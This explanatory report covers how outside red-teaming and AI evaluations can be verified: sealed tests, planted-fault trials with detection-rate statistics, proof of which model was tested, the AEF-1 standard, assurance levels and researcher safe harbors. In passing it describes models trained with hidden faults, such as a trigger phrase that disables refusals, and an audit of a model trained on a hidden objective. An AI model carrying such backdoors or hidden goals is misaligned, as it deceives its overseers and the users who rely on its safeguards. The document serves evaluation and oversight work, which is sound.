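With a cryptographic commitment, a vendor can seal a test and open it later to prove that it hasn't changed. This costs almost nothing, and security researchers have long used it to prove that they knew of a flaw by a certain date. No large red-teaming vendor is known to use it for its tests. It would suit fixed sets of prompts better than human attackers, who can seal their goals and marking rules in advance but not the attacks they devise during the test. A commitment also doesn't show that a test is good. A dishonest vendor could seal five versions and later open the most convenient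 one, so somebody would have to keep a public register with one sealed test for each job.

Vendors could also publish old test items when they replace them, as college-admission exams have done. Outsiders could then judge whether the goals were harmful and whether the grader marked the answers correctly. The 95 attacks Gray Swan released are a small, unrepresentative example.

Publishing retired items can weaken the part of a test that remains secret. ISED warns that developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, so it advises testers to withhold a large proportion of their items. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have trained on them. Some biology questions will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, so a tester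 can never safely publish them.

### Planting faults to test the vendor

A planted-fault trial measures how well the vendor finds faults, whereas the checks above all concern its files. An organiser trains a copy of a model to have hidden faults, such as a phrase that makes it stop refusing harmful requests, and keeps a sealed list of them. The vendor attacks the copy as it would in an ordinary job, without knowing how many faults there are. The organiser then compares the vendor's report with the list.

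Suppose the vendor finds 12 of 20 planted faults, a detection rate of 60%. Twenty is a small number, so the margin is wide. Wilson's formula, a standard one for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.6, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The result is 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. The vendor might therefore miss fewer than a quarter of such faults or more than half. If it had found 60 of 100, the interval would be 50% to 69%, but the organiser would have had to plant five times as many faults.

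Suppose the vendor then tests a real model and reports nine faults. If it also finds 60% of real faults, the model has about 15, and six are still unknown. The ends of the interval give totals of about 12 and 23, before allowing for chance in the second test. A report of no faults wouldn't prove the model safe either, because a vendor that finds 60% of faults would miss a single serious fault 40% of the time.

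These estimates assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Real faults are probably harder to find, because an organiser can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of. If the vendor finds real faults at half the rate of planted ones, nine reported faults imply about 30 in total. The 60% is therefore more useful for comparing vendors on the same planted faults than for estimating how many faults a real model has. The organiser also has to count false alarms, since a vendor might include all 20 planted faults just by reporting 200 suspicions.

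Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. In 2025, Anthropic ran a small AI version of this test. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three found the objective, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. The exercise tested investigation methods on one planted fault, so it doesn't give a detection rate for any vendor.

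A proper trial would be expensive, and the faulty model would need to be kept secure. If a laboratory ran the trial for its own vendor, it could plant easy faults to make the vendor look good. An independent organiser could avoid this by using a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

### Proving which model the vendor tested

A laboratory could give testers a cautious version of a model and sell customers a more helpful one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some cars detected the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI laboratory wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when testers are at work and it controls the computers.

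To rule this out, the laboratory could publish a hash of the model's weights before the test. The computer running the model would then attach proof to each answer, both in the test and for customers, that it came from those weights. A secure enclave could provide this proof. It is a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program it is running without revealing the program's data. The laboratory could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it.

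Researchers have demonstrated parts of this, but it is not yet routine for leading models. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one trial with an enclave could run only fixed question sets, and the tester had to learn the model's design. Existing proposals for zero-knowledge proofs protect the model but let its owner see the whole test. Certifying the weights isn't enough when a system uses more than one model, as Fable 5.1 does. The certificate would also have to record which model answered each request and which filters were on.

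Bucknall and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "mutual privacy problem", in which the tester and the laboratory each need something the other wants to keep private. For example, a tester may need an unprotected model, while the laboratory wants to watch how the tester uses it, and watching would reveal the test.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both the laboratory's and the tester's secrets and tells each only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but laboratories would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. One objection to keeping test methods secret is that laboratories can help testers who explain them. Anthropic once said it could have made METR's audit of a model more effective if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the laboratory could give testers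 more information about the model instead. Testers might then waste time rediscovering known faults, but would stay more independent.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. The non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND among the other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions. Neither Irregular nor Gray Swan is listed as a founder.

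Under AEF-1, evaluators need enough access, computing power and time to explore a model instead of just running a fixed test. They must control their methods and how they present the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. The laboratory must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances.

SecureBio says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model with and without safeguards and reporting which ones it got. It accepts money from some for-profit firms to cover the cost of tests, but never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses whether anyone paid. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. An outsider couldn't repeat a secret test from these disclosures, but could judge what the result applies to.

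*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes stricter terms for evaluators who work inside laboratories. Under its terms, laboratories could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, including security and intellectual property. The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Evaluators would have to have no other significant business with the laboratory, which would exclude a vendor that also sells it filters.

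Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are weaker than those of ordinary scientific journals. The checklist covers staff who work for the laboratory during the evaluation, but not those who left it recently or are discussing a job there. The rules of the journal *PNAS* cover the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about employment. METR disclosed the talks to its readers, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the question would not have required them.

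Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a laboratory's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an evaluator. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls the company. These gaps would be easy to close, but it would be much harder to stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access next time if they write a harsh report. Bak-Coleman lists this worry as a weakness of the standard too.

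The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Like Gujarat's central pool, this body could pay evaluators without making them depend on the companies they test.

### Levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much an outside check relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At AAL-1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

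AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, auditors at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but only after years of continuous auditing with access to all its internal information. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trial audits to make these levels possible. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, such as when a laboratory updates its model.

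If the invented system card gave an assurance level next to the 12%, readers would know how thoroughly anyone had checked the laboratory's account, but not whether the attacks were any good. A high level could even make readers trust a bad test more than they should, unless the auditors also examined the vendor's work. Brundage and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

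Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses this by proposing that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. The developer would then have to make claims precise enough to be disproved. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

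### Protecting researchers whom nobody hired

An uninvited researcher can replicate a finding on a released model without the vendor's files, but risks losing access to the model. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes that laboratories promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Existing promises of this kind covered computer security research but not research on whether a model gives harmful answers. A policy brief on the same research from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the companies' rules at the time as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

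A criminal caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice. A laboratory could check afterwards whether they did, but if it insists on watching the research as it happens, it will see the researcher's attacks and can train its models against them.

A researcher who finds a fault also has to work out whom to tell. Of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, three accepted anonymous reports and eight shared information with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on four laboratories' models might therefore have to fill in four forms with different questions.

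Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free reporting form, to reduce the work of reporting AI flaws. It has six required fields, asks further questions depending on the type of flaw, and can send one report to several developers and public databases. The design's advisers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A standard format makes it easier to see when two people have found the same flaw, as the CVE list already does for ordinary software. But the form gives researchers no legal protection, and developers can still ignore the reports they receive.
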